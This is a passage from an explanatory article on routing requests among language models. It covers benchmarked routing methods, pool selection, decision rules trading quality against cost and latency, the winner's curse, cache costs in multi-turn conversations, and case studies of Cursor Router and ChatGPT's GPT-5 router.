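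Other tests had similar results. Lu, Zhang and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods were only 0.22 points apart on average, and even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. On four of the benchmarks, hard prompts made up 9% to 16% of the total but accounted for more than half of the gap. Shihab and colleagues found that the strongest router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the headroom on four datasets. After correcting for having tried several routers, they could not rule out that the best one gained nothing. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar data when cost was ignored.

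None of this proves that better routers are impossible. A failed router shows only that one method, with one set of training data, did not find a useful pattern. Shihab and colleagues distinguish three quantities: the headroom; the most that any router could gain from the information in the prompt; and the gain of a particular router. The most that any router could gain is never larger than the headroom, but nobody knows how much smaller it is.

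Some of the gap may be out of reach for a router that calls only one model per request, because it can't compare the models' answers before choosing. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that, with ten attempts, perfect selection after seeing the answers would eliminate an average of 82% of the leading model's errors. On Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, it would raise the score from 40.8% to 74.2% and the cost from $2.61 to $122.89.

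### Choosing a smaller pool

Changing the pool can help more than changing the router. In *LLMRouterBench*, the oracle's score rose quickly as the pool grew from very small to moderate, then levelled off. Pools of the models with the highest average scores did better than random pools of the same size. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) reports that pools of more than two models gained at most 1 point, even with perfect knowledge of how difficult each prompt was. It concludes that when a commercial router does worse than random choice, a poor pool is the more likely cause.

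A simple way to build a pool is to start with the best single model and add whichever model correctly answers the most prompts that the pool still gets wrong. The operator repeats this until another model adds too little to justify maintaining it. In the five-prompt example, the operator starts with A, then adds B because it correctly answers prompt 4, which A gets wrong. C doesn't improve quality further, but it may still be worth keeping because it is cheap.

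Shihab and colleagues prove that this method always rescues at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many of the first model's failures as the best possible pool of the same size. In their tests it averaged 99.7%. On new prompts, however, the chosen pools usually did no better than random ones might, and the extra correct answers in the pool did not improve the router's results. An operator should therefore choose the pool on one set of prompts and test the router on another.

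A pool can also have plenty of headroom because its best model is weak. Lu and colleagues compared two pools of eight models on Omni-MATH, one chosen for different patterns of success and the other for the highest average performance. The router recovered more of the headroom in the diverse pool but scored 8 points lower there. Operators should compare pools by their final scores, or by regret measured against the same oracle.

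### When routing pays through savings

On a typical MMLU-Pro question, 76% of the models share the top score, which leaves plenty of room to save money by choosing a cheaper one. In the flagship part of *LLMRouterBench*, an oracle that always chose the cheapest correct model would have cost 82% less than GPT-5. Real routers saved up to 31.7% while matching GPT-5's accuracy, although several could not match it at any price.

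Routing can save money even without a trained router. Lee used a fixed table that assigned one model to each combination of seven task types and three languages. The table got 262 of the 294 questions right on both runs and cost $3.33 per run. Claude Opus 5, the best single model by that measure, got 245 right and cost $7.69 per run. Lee chose the assignments using the same questions used to test them, so the results would probably be worse on new questions.

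An operator with high volume may want a router that cuts the bill by a third even if it never improves an answer. The router still has to beat sending requests at random to a cheap model and an expensive one, in proportions that cost the same as using the router. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, the researchers built a two-model router that avoided the main faults they had found in commercial ones, but its results were still within the margin of error of random choice.

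### When not to build a router

Before scoring the models, Lee's project decided to build a trained router only if the headroom was at least 5 points. The measured headroom was 9.9 points, or 29 questions, counting an answer as correct only if it was right on both runs. But assigning the best model to each task type would recover 21 of the 29, and also taking language into account would recover two more. The remaining six were 2% of the questions, too few to distinguish from run-to-run changes, so the project did not build a trained router.

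An operator can apply the same reasoning in four steps. The 5-point minimum is a judgement, and an operator might set it lower if errors would have serious consequences.

1. Measure the headroom on prompts that played no part in choosing the best single model, counting only answers that hold up on a second run. If it is below 5 points, don't build a router to improve quality. Use the best single model, or go to step 4 if the aim is to save money.
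2. Try a fixed table with one model for each task type. If the headroom left over is no larger than the usual change between runs, use the table.
3. Train one simple router and compare it with the best single model and the table on new prompts. If the 95% interval for its lead over the better of the two includes zero, don't use it to improve quality.
4. To save money, compare the router with the table, and with a random mix of models that costs the same. Don't build it if it fails to beat them, or if the savings won't cover its upkeep.

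The last condition rules out many small operators. A company that spends $2,000 a month on models and cuts the bill by 30% saves $600 a month. In the earlier example, generating fresh answers from eight models on 5,000 prompts cost $1,200, so retesting the pool every month would cost twice as much as the router saves.

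## Predicting the best model for each request

A router uses past evaluation scores to choose a model for a prompt that no model has answered yet. Most routers do this in two steps. A predictor estimates how well each candidate model would answer, and a selector uses those estimates to pick one. Routers differ mainly in the predictor, while the selector is usually a single formula.

### The decision rule

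Let q̂ₖ be the predicted quality of model k's answer and cₖ its expected cost. The router picks the model with the highest value of

q̂ₖ − λcₖ.

As before, λ is the quality the operator will give up to save a unit of cost, here one dollar. The table shows the result for three models at three values of λ.

| Model | Predicted quality | Cost | Result at λ = 0.2 | Result at λ = 2 | Result at λ = 10 |
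|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | $0.10 | **0.880** | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.86 | $0.03 | 0.854 | **0.80** | 0.56 |
| C | 0.70 | $0.005 | 0.699 | 0.69 | **0.65** |

A's answer is better than B's by 0.04 and costs 7 cents more, so A wins while λ is below 0.04/0.07, or about 0.57 per dollar. B's answer is better than C's by 0.16 and costs 2.5 cents more, so B wins when λ is between about 0.57 and 0.16/0.025, or 6.4 per dollar. Above 6.4, C wins.

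Errors in predicted scores affect a router's choice only if they change the differences between models. If every model's predicted score is 0.05 too high, the choice stays the same. If only model B's score is 0.05 too high, a router that ignores cost will choose B over model A even when A is better by slightly less than 0.05.

With two models, the rule chooses the more expensive one if its predicted lead exceeds a cutoff of λ times the price gap. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* notes that the operator must reset this cutoff whenever the price gap changes, even if the models' quality stays the same. In the example, if A's price fell to 5 cents, the rule would choose A for λ up to 2 instead of 0.57.

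When the predictor and selector are separate, as in Amazon's router by Feng and colleagues, an operator can change the trade-off without retraining anything. The main methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it needs in advance | How it chooses | Extra work for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Someone to write them | The first matching rule names a model | Almost none |
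| Similar past prompts | A score matrix | Averages each model's scores on the most similar prompts | An embedding and a search |
| Clusters | A score matrix | Combines each model's results in the nearest groups of prompts | An embedding and a few comparisons |
| Regression | A score matrix | A formula predicts each model's score | An embedding and a short calculation |
| Pairwise preferences | Verdicts on pairs of answers | Estimates the chance that the stronger model's answer wins | An embedding and a short calculation |
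| Small language model | Categories, with a model for each | Labels the request and looks up the model | One run of the small model |
| Cascade | Graded answers, to set the check | Accepts the first answer or tries another model | A check, and sometimes a second answer |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks that a program can grade, and many trial runs | A trained language model answers or calls others | One or more runs of that model |

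### Embeddings

Several of these methods rely on embeddings. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the list for "How do I reset my password?" is close to the one for "I can't log in" and far from the one for a calculus problem. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, divided by the product of the lists' magnitudes. A list's magnitude is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. Real embeddings often have between 384 and 4,096 numbers.

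The choice of embedding model seems to matter little. *LLMRouterBench* replaced a 7-billion-parameter embedding model with two much smaller ones and found no significant difference in three routers' results.

### Hand-written rules

A rule can choose a model using features that a program can check quickly, such as the request's length, its language, whether it includes an image, or which part of the product it came from. A company might send requests with code to one model, very long documents to another, and everything else to the model that performs best overall. According to Moslem and Kelleher, researchers have also used rare words, idioms and complex syntax as signs of difficulty.

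Rules take almost no computation, and anyone can see why a request went where it did. They are also the right way to enforce hard limits, such as excluding models that can't read images when a request contains one. But surface features such as length are a poor guide to difficulty. A ten-word question can be a research problem in mathematics, while the task for a ten-page contract may only be to find its date.

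The best rules are based on a score matrix rather than intuition. Lee's fixed table of task types was one such rule, and it would have captured most of the available gain.

### Looking up similar past prompts

This method, called k-nearest neighbours or kNN, assumes that a model will do about as well on a new prompt as it did on similar ones. IBM's early router used it with five neighbours. *RouteBalance* (2026) describes a version with 50 that weights each neighbour by 1/(d + 0.000001), where d is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so the closest prompts count most. This version also predicts the length of each model's answer in the same way, so the router can estimate the cost.

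Suppose a router uses three neighbours, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their weights are about 10, 5 and 2.5. If a model got the first and third right, its predicted quality is (10 + 2.5)/17.5 = 0.71. A model that got the second and third right gets (5 + 2.5)/17.5 = 0.43. If a new prompt exactly matches a stored one, the stored prompt gets a weight of one million, so one past answer, which may have been a lucky guess, determines the prediction.

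Using too few neighbours makes the predictions noisy. Varangot-Reille and colleagues report that routers using only the single nearest prompt often do worse than choosing at random. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) compared 12 router set-ups on ten text benchmarks, using a score that covers the whole trade-off between quality and cost. A lookup with 10 neighbours scored 49.2 and one with 100 scored 52.7, compared with 40.4 for random choice and 64.9 for the oracle.

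Li's data supported the underlying assumption. He grouped pairs of prompts by the distance between their embeddings and found that the models' results were more alike when the prompts were closer, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.88 on two benchmarks. Averaging over groups hides much of the variation, though, so a single neighbour is a weaker guide than these correlations suggest.

Lookup's performance also fell relatively little on unfamiliar prompts. When Li built routers from one RouterBench dataset and tested them on others, the lookup with 100 neighbours lost 2.6 points, the least of any method, while a form of matrix factorisation lost 6.7.

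A useful variation picks the cheapest model that succeeded on at least a set share of the similar prompts. Varangot-Reille and colleagues describe such a router for writing database queries. Its queries were correct 60.1% of the time, compared with 61.0% for GPT-4o, but it cut costs by only about 9% because it still sent 81% of requests to GPT-4o.

### Grouping prompts into clusters

A lookup has to store and search every training prompt. A clustering router sorts them into groups in advance and keeps only each model's results for each group. *Beyond GPT-5* (2025) describes Avengers-Pro, a router that works this way:

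1. It converts 70% of a set of 2,603 benchmark prompts into embeddings of 4,096 numbers.
2. It sorts them into 60 clusters with an algorithm called k-means, which assigns each prompt to the nearest of 60 centres, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. For each cluster, it records each model's accuracy and cost, and rescales both so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1.
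4. For a new prompt, it finds the four nearest clusters and adds up each model's score in them. The score is αp + (1 − α)(1 − c), where p is the rescaled accuracy and c the rescaled cost. The model with the highest total gets the request.

Setting α to 1 ignores cost, and setting it to 0 ignores quality.

The rescaling discards the absolute size of the accuracy gaps between models. If three models score 90%, 86% and 70% in a cluster, their rescaled accuracies are 1, 0.8 and 0. If they score 71.0%, 70.8% and 70.0%, the rescaled values are the same. The router will therefore accept the same extra cost for a lead of 0.2 points as for one of 4 points. The plain rule, q̂ₖ − λcₖ, doesn't have this problem.

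Avengers-Pro chose among eight models and averaged 66.7% on six benchmarks. GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, the best single model, averaged 62.3% at about the same cost. With a lower α, the router matched GPT-5's average at 27% lower cost.

More than half of the 4.4-point gain came from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that supplied only about 60 of the test prompts. The training and test prompts came from the same six benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how the router would handle other kinds of request. The 60 clusters contain about 1,800 training prompts, an average of about 30 each. A model's score on 30 prompts can easily be off by 9 points, which is a good reason to combine four clusters.

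Clustering is otherwise simple to set up and inspect. It uses a ready-made embedding model and needs no further neural network training, and an operator can read the table of clusters to see which model leads in each. In *The Avengers*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier version whose only setting was the number of clusters, and report that it worked with various embedding models and clustering algorithms.

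### Predicting every model's score by regression

A regression router learns a formula that predicts each model's score from the prompt's embedding x. The simplest is linear:

q̂ₖ = wₖ · x + bₖ.

Each model k has its own list of weights wₖ and constant bₖ. Training chooses the values that bring the predictions as close as possible to the scores in the matrix. With 384-number embeddings and eight models, there are 3,080 values to learn, and an ordinary computer can learn them quickly.

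In Li's comparison, linear regression had the highest average score, 53.1, just ahead of the lookup's 52.7. More complex designs, which used graph networks or attention (the mechanism inside language models), scored between 46.4 and 51.8. They took about 870 to 910 seconds to route all of RouterBench, even on graphics processors, while the lookup took 66 seconds on an ordinary processor.

A router can predict cost with a second formula and use both predictions in its decision rule, as *CARROT* does. *CARROT* shows mathematically that, as the amount of data grows, the error of this approach shrinks at the best rate any router could achieve with the same data.

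Some routers instead learn to predict the best model directly. This works badly when many models tie for best, and it builds one trade-off between quality and cost into the router. Predicting every model's score avoids both problems.

Better training improves routers slightly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues trained eight routers with 13 times as much data and a larger embedding model, which they also fully retrained. Average accuracy rose by 1.24 points, to 69.4%. A plain lookup matched that average using the extra data and the larger embedding model without retraining it.

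When one model answered a prompt correctly and another didn't, the lookup ranked the correct one higher 66.5% of the time on the researchers' own benchmark. Eleven other routers did so between 63.7% and 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The routers chose much the same mix of models for hard prompts as for all prompts, which suggests that they had mostly learned which models are strong overall.

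### Learning from pairwise preferences

Some evaluators have only judgments of which of two answers is better, not scores. In 2024, Ong and colleagues used this kind of data to build RouteLLM, which chose between GPT-4 and the much cheaper Mixtral 8x7B. Both models are now obsolete, but the method still appears in comparisons of routers.

The researchers' main data source was 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The votes covered 64 models, so each pair of models had, on average, less than 0.1% of them. To get enough data, the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers, treated the top two tiers as "strong" and the third as "weak", and learned from contests between the two groups.

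RouteLLM's best-known version uses matrix factorisation, a technique from systems that recommend films. It learns a list of numbers v for each model and converts the prompt's embedding into a list u of the same length. The model's score on that prompt is

δ = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼuⱼ,

where the weights wⱼ are also learned. The probability that the strong model's answer wins is then

P = 1/(1 + e^−(δ_strong − δ_weak)).

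If the scores are 1.2 and 0.8, P is about 60%. The router uses the strong model when P reaches a chosen threshold, so with a threshold of 70% this request would go to the weak model.

The results depended heavily on whether the training data resembled the test. The table shows what share of requests had to go to GPT-4 to recover half of the quality gap between the two models. A router that chose at random would have to send about 50% of requests to GPT-4.

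| Test | Votes only | Votes plus extra data |
|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (open-ended questions) | 25% | 13% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 45% | 35% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 54% | 39% |

For MT Bench and GSM8K, the extra data was about 120,000 comparisons, which cost around $700 to have GPT-4 judge. For MMLU, it was only about 1,500 questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data. Larger routers needed more data. One based on BERT, an older language model, did much worse than random choice on MT Bench when trained on votes alone.

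Running the matrix factorisation router cost $3.32 per million requests, which is negligible compared with the cost of the answers. Its main weakness is that it predicts the probability of a win but not the size of the win. It treats a 60% chance of a slightly better-written answer the same as a 60% chance of avoiding a serious mistake, so an operator who already has scores should use them directly.

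### Asking a small language model

A router can also use a small language model to classify each request. NVIDIA's example software, *LLM Router*, uses a model with 1.7 billion parameters to label the request's intent and then recommends a model. This needs a graphics processor with at least 16 GB of memory. The vLLM Semantic Router, which Moslem and Kelleher describe, uses a text classifier to decide whether a request needs step-by-step reasoning.

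Routing by category lets an operator define the categories in plain language before collecting any training data. But a label such as "legal question" doesn't predict how well each model will answer. Someone still has to use a score matrix to decide which model is best at legal questions, and every request in that category then goes to the same model, however hard the question.

Embeddings may be a cheaper way to identify a request's intent than a language model. In one study that Varangot-Reille and colleagues cite, using embeddings to look up several similar prompts identified the intent of about 90% of requests, roughly as many as a language model did.

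### Cascades that check the first answer

By the time a cascade checks its first answer, the cost of that answer is already spent. If r is the answer's estimated quality, trying another model is worthwhile when

q̂_next − r > λc_next.

Suppose model C from the first example answers first, model B is next, and λ is 2 per dollar. Calling B costs 3 cents, which is worth 0.06 of quality, so the cascade should accept any answer from C rated at least 0.80.

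A cascade depends on its check, which might run tests on code, use the probabilities the model gave to its own words, or have another model judge the answer. Suppose C is right on 70% of prompts, and the check accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The cascade then accepts 72% of C's answers and sends the other 28% of prompts to B. Those prompts are harder than average, so suppose B gets 70% of them right instead of its usual 86%. The cascade is right on 82.6% of prompts and costs 1.3 cents per request, compared with 86% and 3 cents for B alone. If the check accepted the same share of answers at random, accuracy would be only about 74.5%.

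*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) combines the two designs. After each answer, its system can stop or call whichever model looks best next, instead of following a fixed order. The system outperformed the other strategies tested, but the gains depended on good estimates of answer quality. Cascades are therefore better suited to tasks whose answers can be checked easily and reliably, such as code with tests, than to essays or advice.

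### Routers trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, used it to turn a 7-billion-parameter language model into a router. For each request, the model can answer by itself or call any of 12 others, then write its own answer from theirs or pass one on unchanged. The reward is

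R × (K − λC),

where R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, K is a fixed bonus, and C is the total cost of the calls. With K = 1 and λ = 2 per dollar, a correct answer that cost 10 cents earns 0.8. A wrong answer earns nothing, whether it cost a cent or a dollar, so the reward gives no reason to save money on tasks that no model can solve.

On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, xRouter scored 83% at 0.32 cents per question. GPT-5, used as the router without special training, scored 84% at 2.9 cents. The small model GPT-5-nano, also untrained for routing, scored 82% at 0.18 cents. GPT-5-nano was cheaper than this version of xRouter on all eight tests in that comparison and at least as accurate on three.

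Using one model for everything was sometimes better too. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5-mini scored 76.8%, while the same version of xRouter scored 71.7% at almost the same cost. xRouter did far better on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, where it scored 67.7% and the best single model scored 44.8%. However, GPT-5 scored only 17.6% on that test, while *Beyond GPT-5* reports a GPT-5 score of 88.4% on a later version. Some of xRouter's lead may therefore come from a fault in how the single models were run.

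The trade-off was also hard to control. Qian and colleagues trained three versions with different cost penalties, and a higher penalty didn't always lower the cost. On MATH-500, the version with the middle penalty was the cheapest. An operator who wants a different balance has to retrain the router and test whether the new version achieves it.

The router's developers had hoped it would learn to switch models partway through a task or use several models to refine an answer. Instead, it learned to read the request, pick a model and format the response, which a much simpler router can do.

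### Why the highest prediction tends to be too high

All these predictions contain errors, and choosing the highest one favours models whose predictions are too high. If three models would each be right 80% of the time on some type of prompt, and each prediction has a typical random error of 5 points, the highest of the three predictions will average about 84%. With ten models it will average about 88%, although every model is still right 80% of the time. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, or the winner's curse.

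More data reduces the problem slowly. For M models with k graded answers each, Chen gives an upper limit of √(ln M/(2k)) on the average overestimate, if the answers are independent. The limit is 20 percentage points for 11 models with 30 answers each, and halving it takes four times as many answers. The actual overestimate is usually much smaller than the limit.

The curse can also make a router choose the wrong model, especially when it has less data on some models than on others. Suppose model A is right 82% of the time and has answered 400 test prompts, while model B is right 78% of the time and has answered 25. B will have the higher measured score about 32% of the time because its score is noisier.

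One remedy is to shrink each estimate toward an average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies a different selection problem, gives a formula that also applies here. On average, the chosen candidate's true lead is its measured lead multiplied by

h² = real variance ÷ (real variance + error variance).

Suppose model A is right on 82% of all prompts and 84% of the 30 in one cluster, while model B is right on 76% overall and 90% in the cluster. The error variance of a score on 30 prompts is about 0.16/30 = 0.0053. If a model's true accuracy typically varies by 5 points between clusters, the variance in true accuracy is 0.0025, and h² is about 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0053) = 0.32. B's estimate for the cluster shrinks to 76 + 0.32 × 14 = 80.5%, and A's to 82 + 0.32 × 2 = 82.6%, so the router should choose A despite B's 6-point lead in the cluster.

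Shrinking estimates toward each model's overall average favours models that are strong everywhere, and these are often expensive. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) examines routers that pick an expensive model when a cheaper one would do as well. According to the paper, random errors make these choices unstable, but only a lasting difference between the models' predicted scores pushes them consistently toward the expensive one. Operators who shrink their estimates should therefore check how often the router picks a more expensive model for an equally good answer.

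A second remedy is to require a minimum margin. The router uses the best single model unless another model's predicted lead is larger than, say, two standard errors. IBM's router used a version of this rule.

The third is to use the best single model whenever the router is unsure. For a router that looks up similar stored prompts, Li suggests two warning signs: the nearest prompts are unusually far from the request, or the best model differs among them. Based on the earlier tests on 66 models, this default seems to prevent losses more than it creates gains.

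### When a simple method is enough

The leading methods score about the same, so operators should usually choose between them on cost and ease of upkeep. For most operators who need more than a fixed table, that means trying a lookup, clusters or linear regression on the same embeddings. All three can use one score matrix, so comparing them takes little extra work. Clusters are the easiest to inspect, a lookup works best on unfamiliar prompts, and regression needs the least storage.

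Li recommends first checking whether similar prompts favour similar models. If the correlation is weak, a trained formula may do better than looking up similar prompts. He also thinks complex methods may be justified for rare kinds of request with few similar examples, for tasks that combine several subjects, and when the models' performance changes quickly.

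## Setting the balance of quality, cost and speed in a live product

The prediction methods described so far treat each prompt as if nothing came before it. But in a live product, a request is often one turn of a longer conversation, where a turn is one user message and the model's response. According to *MultiTurnRoute*, 41% of the conversations in WildChat, a large dataset of real chatbot use, have more than one turn.

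Earlier turns can change what a message means. "What should I eat?" is a medical question if it follows a discussion of COVID symptoms. Giving the router the whole conversation doesn't always help, because a long block of code in an earlier answer can outweigh a short new question about something else. The router in *MultiTurnRoute* therefore keeps a compact record of the conversation and learns how much of it to use for each new message.

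### Why switching models costs money

A language model has no memory between turns, so the program sends it the whole conversation each time. The provider can save the model's internal calculations for earlier text in a key-value cache and charge less for that text. *MultiTurnRoute* cites Claude Sonnet prices of $3.00 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.30 per million cached tokens. A different model can't use those saved calculations and has to process the conversation from the start.

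The cost of a turn is therefore

p₁N + p₂H + p₃A,

where N is the number of input tokens that the model hasn't cached, H is the number it has, A is the length of its answer, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the prices per token.

Suppose a conversation has reached 50,000 tokens on a model with those input prices and an output price of $15 per million tokens. A second model has prices a third as high. For a 500-token answer, staying with the first model costs 1.5 cents for the cached conversation and 0.75 cents for the answer, or 2.25 cents. Switching costs 5 cents for the conversation and 0.25 cents for the answer, or 5.25 cents, more than twice as much. After that, the second model has its own cache, so each later turn costs about 0.75 cents instead of 2.25, and the switch breaks even on the third turn. The router has to predict whether the conversation will last that long.

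Researchers make different assumptions about the cost of switching back to a model used earlier in a conversation. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) counts the whole conversation at full price after any switch. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a router for tasks that use external tools, assumes that each model keeps its own cache. Switching from model A to B and back to A then incurs the full price only for the text added since A's last turn. Providers delete caches after a while, so the first assumption is safer for slow conversations and the second for quick ones.

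Avoiding switches between models doesn't always save money. *Switchcraft* reports that, in replayed test conversations, caching cut the estimated cost of routing every turn by 64.7%. Choosing a model on the first turn and keeping it cost a further 19.2% less, but answer accuracy fell by 5.74 points. A compromise kept the current model as long as it seemed likely enough to be right. This was about as accurate as routing every turn but cost 7.3% more, perhaps because it kept expensive models on easy turns.

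A router that includes the cache in each model's price can avoid both mistakes. The router in *MultiTurnRoute* does this. It matched the strongest of five models and cost up to 20.3% less than the best competing router.

### Waiting time and the operating point

Switching models also makes users wait, because the new model has to read the whole conversation before producing its first word. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) notes that this delay grows with the conversation's length. Converting one model's cache into a form that another can use may be faster, but it can introduce errors.

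Reasoning models cause longer delays because they work through a problem before answering, sometimes for minutes. A router can include time in its decision rule by choosing the model with the highest value of

q̂ₖ − λcₖ − μtₖ,

where tₖ is the expected wait and μ is the amount of quality the operator will give up to save a second. Suppose a reasoning model has a predicted quality of 0.90, costs 3 cents and takes 60 seconds, while a fast model has a predicted quality of 0.80, costs 0.3 cents and takes 5 seconds.

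| Value of a cent (λ) | Value of a second (μ) | Reasoning model | Fast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | **0.810** | 0.792 |
| 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.750 | **0.786** |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.750 | **0.787** |

The two models are the same in every row. Only the operating point, the chosen setting of the trade-off, has changed.

One way to choose λ is to estimate the cost of a wrong answer. If quality is the probability of a correct answer and each wrong answer leads to a $5 support call, a cent is worth 1/500, or 0.002, of quality. If a wrong answer costs only 33 cents, a cent is worth about 0.03. Most products don't show users these numbers but offer named modes or effort levels, and the company decides what each name means.

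### Cursor Router

Cursor launched a router in its code editor for business customers on July 22, 2026. Cursor said that about 60% of its developers used a single model for most of their work, so they paid top prices for routine tasks. The company trained the router on more than 600,000 live requests.

In August, O'Keefe and Volkov described the router's two-stage decision in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*. In the first stage, a predictor called Compass estimates how likely the user is to be satisfied with the response. In live use, 96% of the turns it rated safest went well, compared with 71% of those it rated riskiest. Turns that score above a threshold go to Grok, an inexpensive model. The rest go to the second stage, so raising the threshold sends more work to expensive models.

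Compass gives each turn a single score that doesn't depend on which model answers it, so the score measures the turn's difficulty. Difficulty alone doesn't justify using a better model, because paying more gains nothing if every model would fail.

The second stage deals with this by comparing models on similar work. It labels each turn by subject (such as databases), task (such as fixing a bug) and other features (such as whether the change is visual). O'Keefe and Volkov found that no model was best at everything.

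| Model | Where it did well |
|---|---|
| Grok | Routine work, such as Git commands (which track versions of code) and general database operations |
| Sol | Planning and understanding an existing codebase |
| Opus | Running and maintaining systems, database queries, and making code faster |
| Fable | Debugging and visual work |

An expensive model qualifies for a type of work only if Cursor is about 75% confident that it does better than the cheap model, Grok. This is a low bar, because a model that is really no better than Grok will pass by luck one time in four. The measured lead a model needs also depends on how much data there is. If satisfaction is around 80%, the expensive model needs a lead of about 6 points when each model has 40 turns of a given type, but only 0.6 points when each has 4,000. A better model may therefore fail to qualify for rare types of work.

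An optimiser then chooses the mix of qualifying models that should raise satisfaction most within the average budget per turn. Suppose half of the difficult turns are debugging and half are writing tests. Fable costs 20 cents more than Grok on either, and it raises satisfaction by 6 points on debugging and 1 point on tests. If the budget allows an extra 10 cents per turn on average, the optimiser will use Fable for all the debugging and Grok for all the tests. Because the budget is an average, the model that one developer gets can depend on what other developers are asking for.

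Customers choose one of three modes, called Intelligence, Balance and Cost. O'Keefe and Volkov explain that in Intelligence and Balance, the Compass threshold and the budget together determine the operating point.

#### Satisfaction and savings

Cursor judges users' satisfaction by what they do next, treating a move to another task as a strong positive signal and a correction of the AI as a strong negative one. It also tracks how much of the AI's code remains in the project over time.

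At launch, Cursor reported that Intelligence mode came close to Fable on satisfaction at about 60% lower cost, and that Balance mode did better than Opus 4.8 at about 36% lower cost. By August, according to O'Keefe and Volkov, Intelligence had overtaken Fable, and the savings had grown to 68% for Intelligence and 41% for Balance.

Cursor also measured the cost per commit (a saved set of changes to the code). The cost was $6.76 in Intelligence mode and $4.63 in Balance mode, compared with $12.69 for Fable 5 and $7.34 for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about the same as Intelligence mode, but users were less satisfied with it.

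Balance mode costs 37% less per commit than Opus 4.8, which agrees with the 36% saving in the main results. Intelligence mode costs 47% less per commit than Fable, well short of the 60% saving in the main results. If the 60% is a saving per request and both figures cover similar work, developers made about a third more requests for each commit in Intelligence mode. The work may also have differed, for example if people chose Fable for larger changes. Either way, the cost of finished work is more useful to a buyer than the cost of a request.

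#### Live tests and their limits

Cursor based these claims on A/B tests, which randomly assign live traffic to different versions of a product and compare the results. Cursor argues that benchmarks are small, differ from real work and reduce success to a marking scheme. Benchmarks also leave out the cost of losing a cache when the router switches models. Cursor still used recorded data to tune its thresholds and budgets and to discard weak designs before testing the rest on users.

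Randomly assigning requests in a live test also avoids selective feedback, because each model gets a fair sample. But the test is only as good as its measure of success. A satisfied user may have missed a mistake, a correction may only mean that the developer changed their mind, and flawed code can stay in a project for months.

This matters more when the same signal trains the router. Suppose the cheap model makes a hidden mistake in 6% of database changes, the expensive model does so in 2%, and the mistakes surface weeks later. Users move on equally often after both, so Compass learns to treat these turns as safe for the cheap model. The router then saves the most money on work where mistakes are hardest to see. Cursor could reduce this risk by adding signals that don't depend on the user's reaction, such as automated tests, security scans and later bug fixes to the same code.

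Cursor is also testing a product it sells, on private data, with a measure and comparisons it chose itself. In early access, three large customers saved 30–50% compared with what the same traffic would have cost at Opus 4.8's prices. That calculation assumes that Opus would have used the same number of tokens and that the customers would otherwise have used Opus for everything. In August, Cursor still reported savings against Fable and Opus 4.8, although it had already added the newer Opus 5 to the router's pool. A customer deciding whether to use the router today needs to know how it compares with the best single model now available.

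Customers can check the savings against their own bills. Quality is harder to check, but a company could give the router to a random half of its developers and compare how many bugs later appear in each half's code.

### ChatGPT's router

Cursor's users are mostly professionals who can check the code they get by running it. ChatGPT's router had to serve hundreds of millions of people asking about anything, many of whom couldn't check the answer.

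According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the router at launch on August 7, 2025 chose between its fast and reasoning models based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Once users reached their usage limit, smaller versions of the models handled their requests.

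The third signal could correct some of the errors caused by relying on satisfaction, at least for questions with known answers. The first signal misses people who don't know that there are several models, because they never switch. OpenAI's post doesn't give the weight of each signal.

#### The first days

The router failed almost at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on August 8 that the "autoswitcher" had been down for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said OpenAI was also changing the decision boundary, the point at which a request goes to the reasoning model, so that users would get the right model more often. According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), some requests had failed to reach the reasoning model.

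Users also complained that OpenAI had withdrawn older models they were attached to, and some critics thought GPT-5 was not much of an advance. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many users disliked the loss of control and that some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman that perfecting a router could be as hard as building Amazon's recommendation system, which took years.

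Within days, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying users and added manual controls. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* quotes Altman saying "most users will want Auto".

#### More reasoning, then less

The router greatly increased the use of reasoning models. Shortly after the launch, Altman said their use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Many free users were getting reasoning-model answers, which they had rarely or never asked for.

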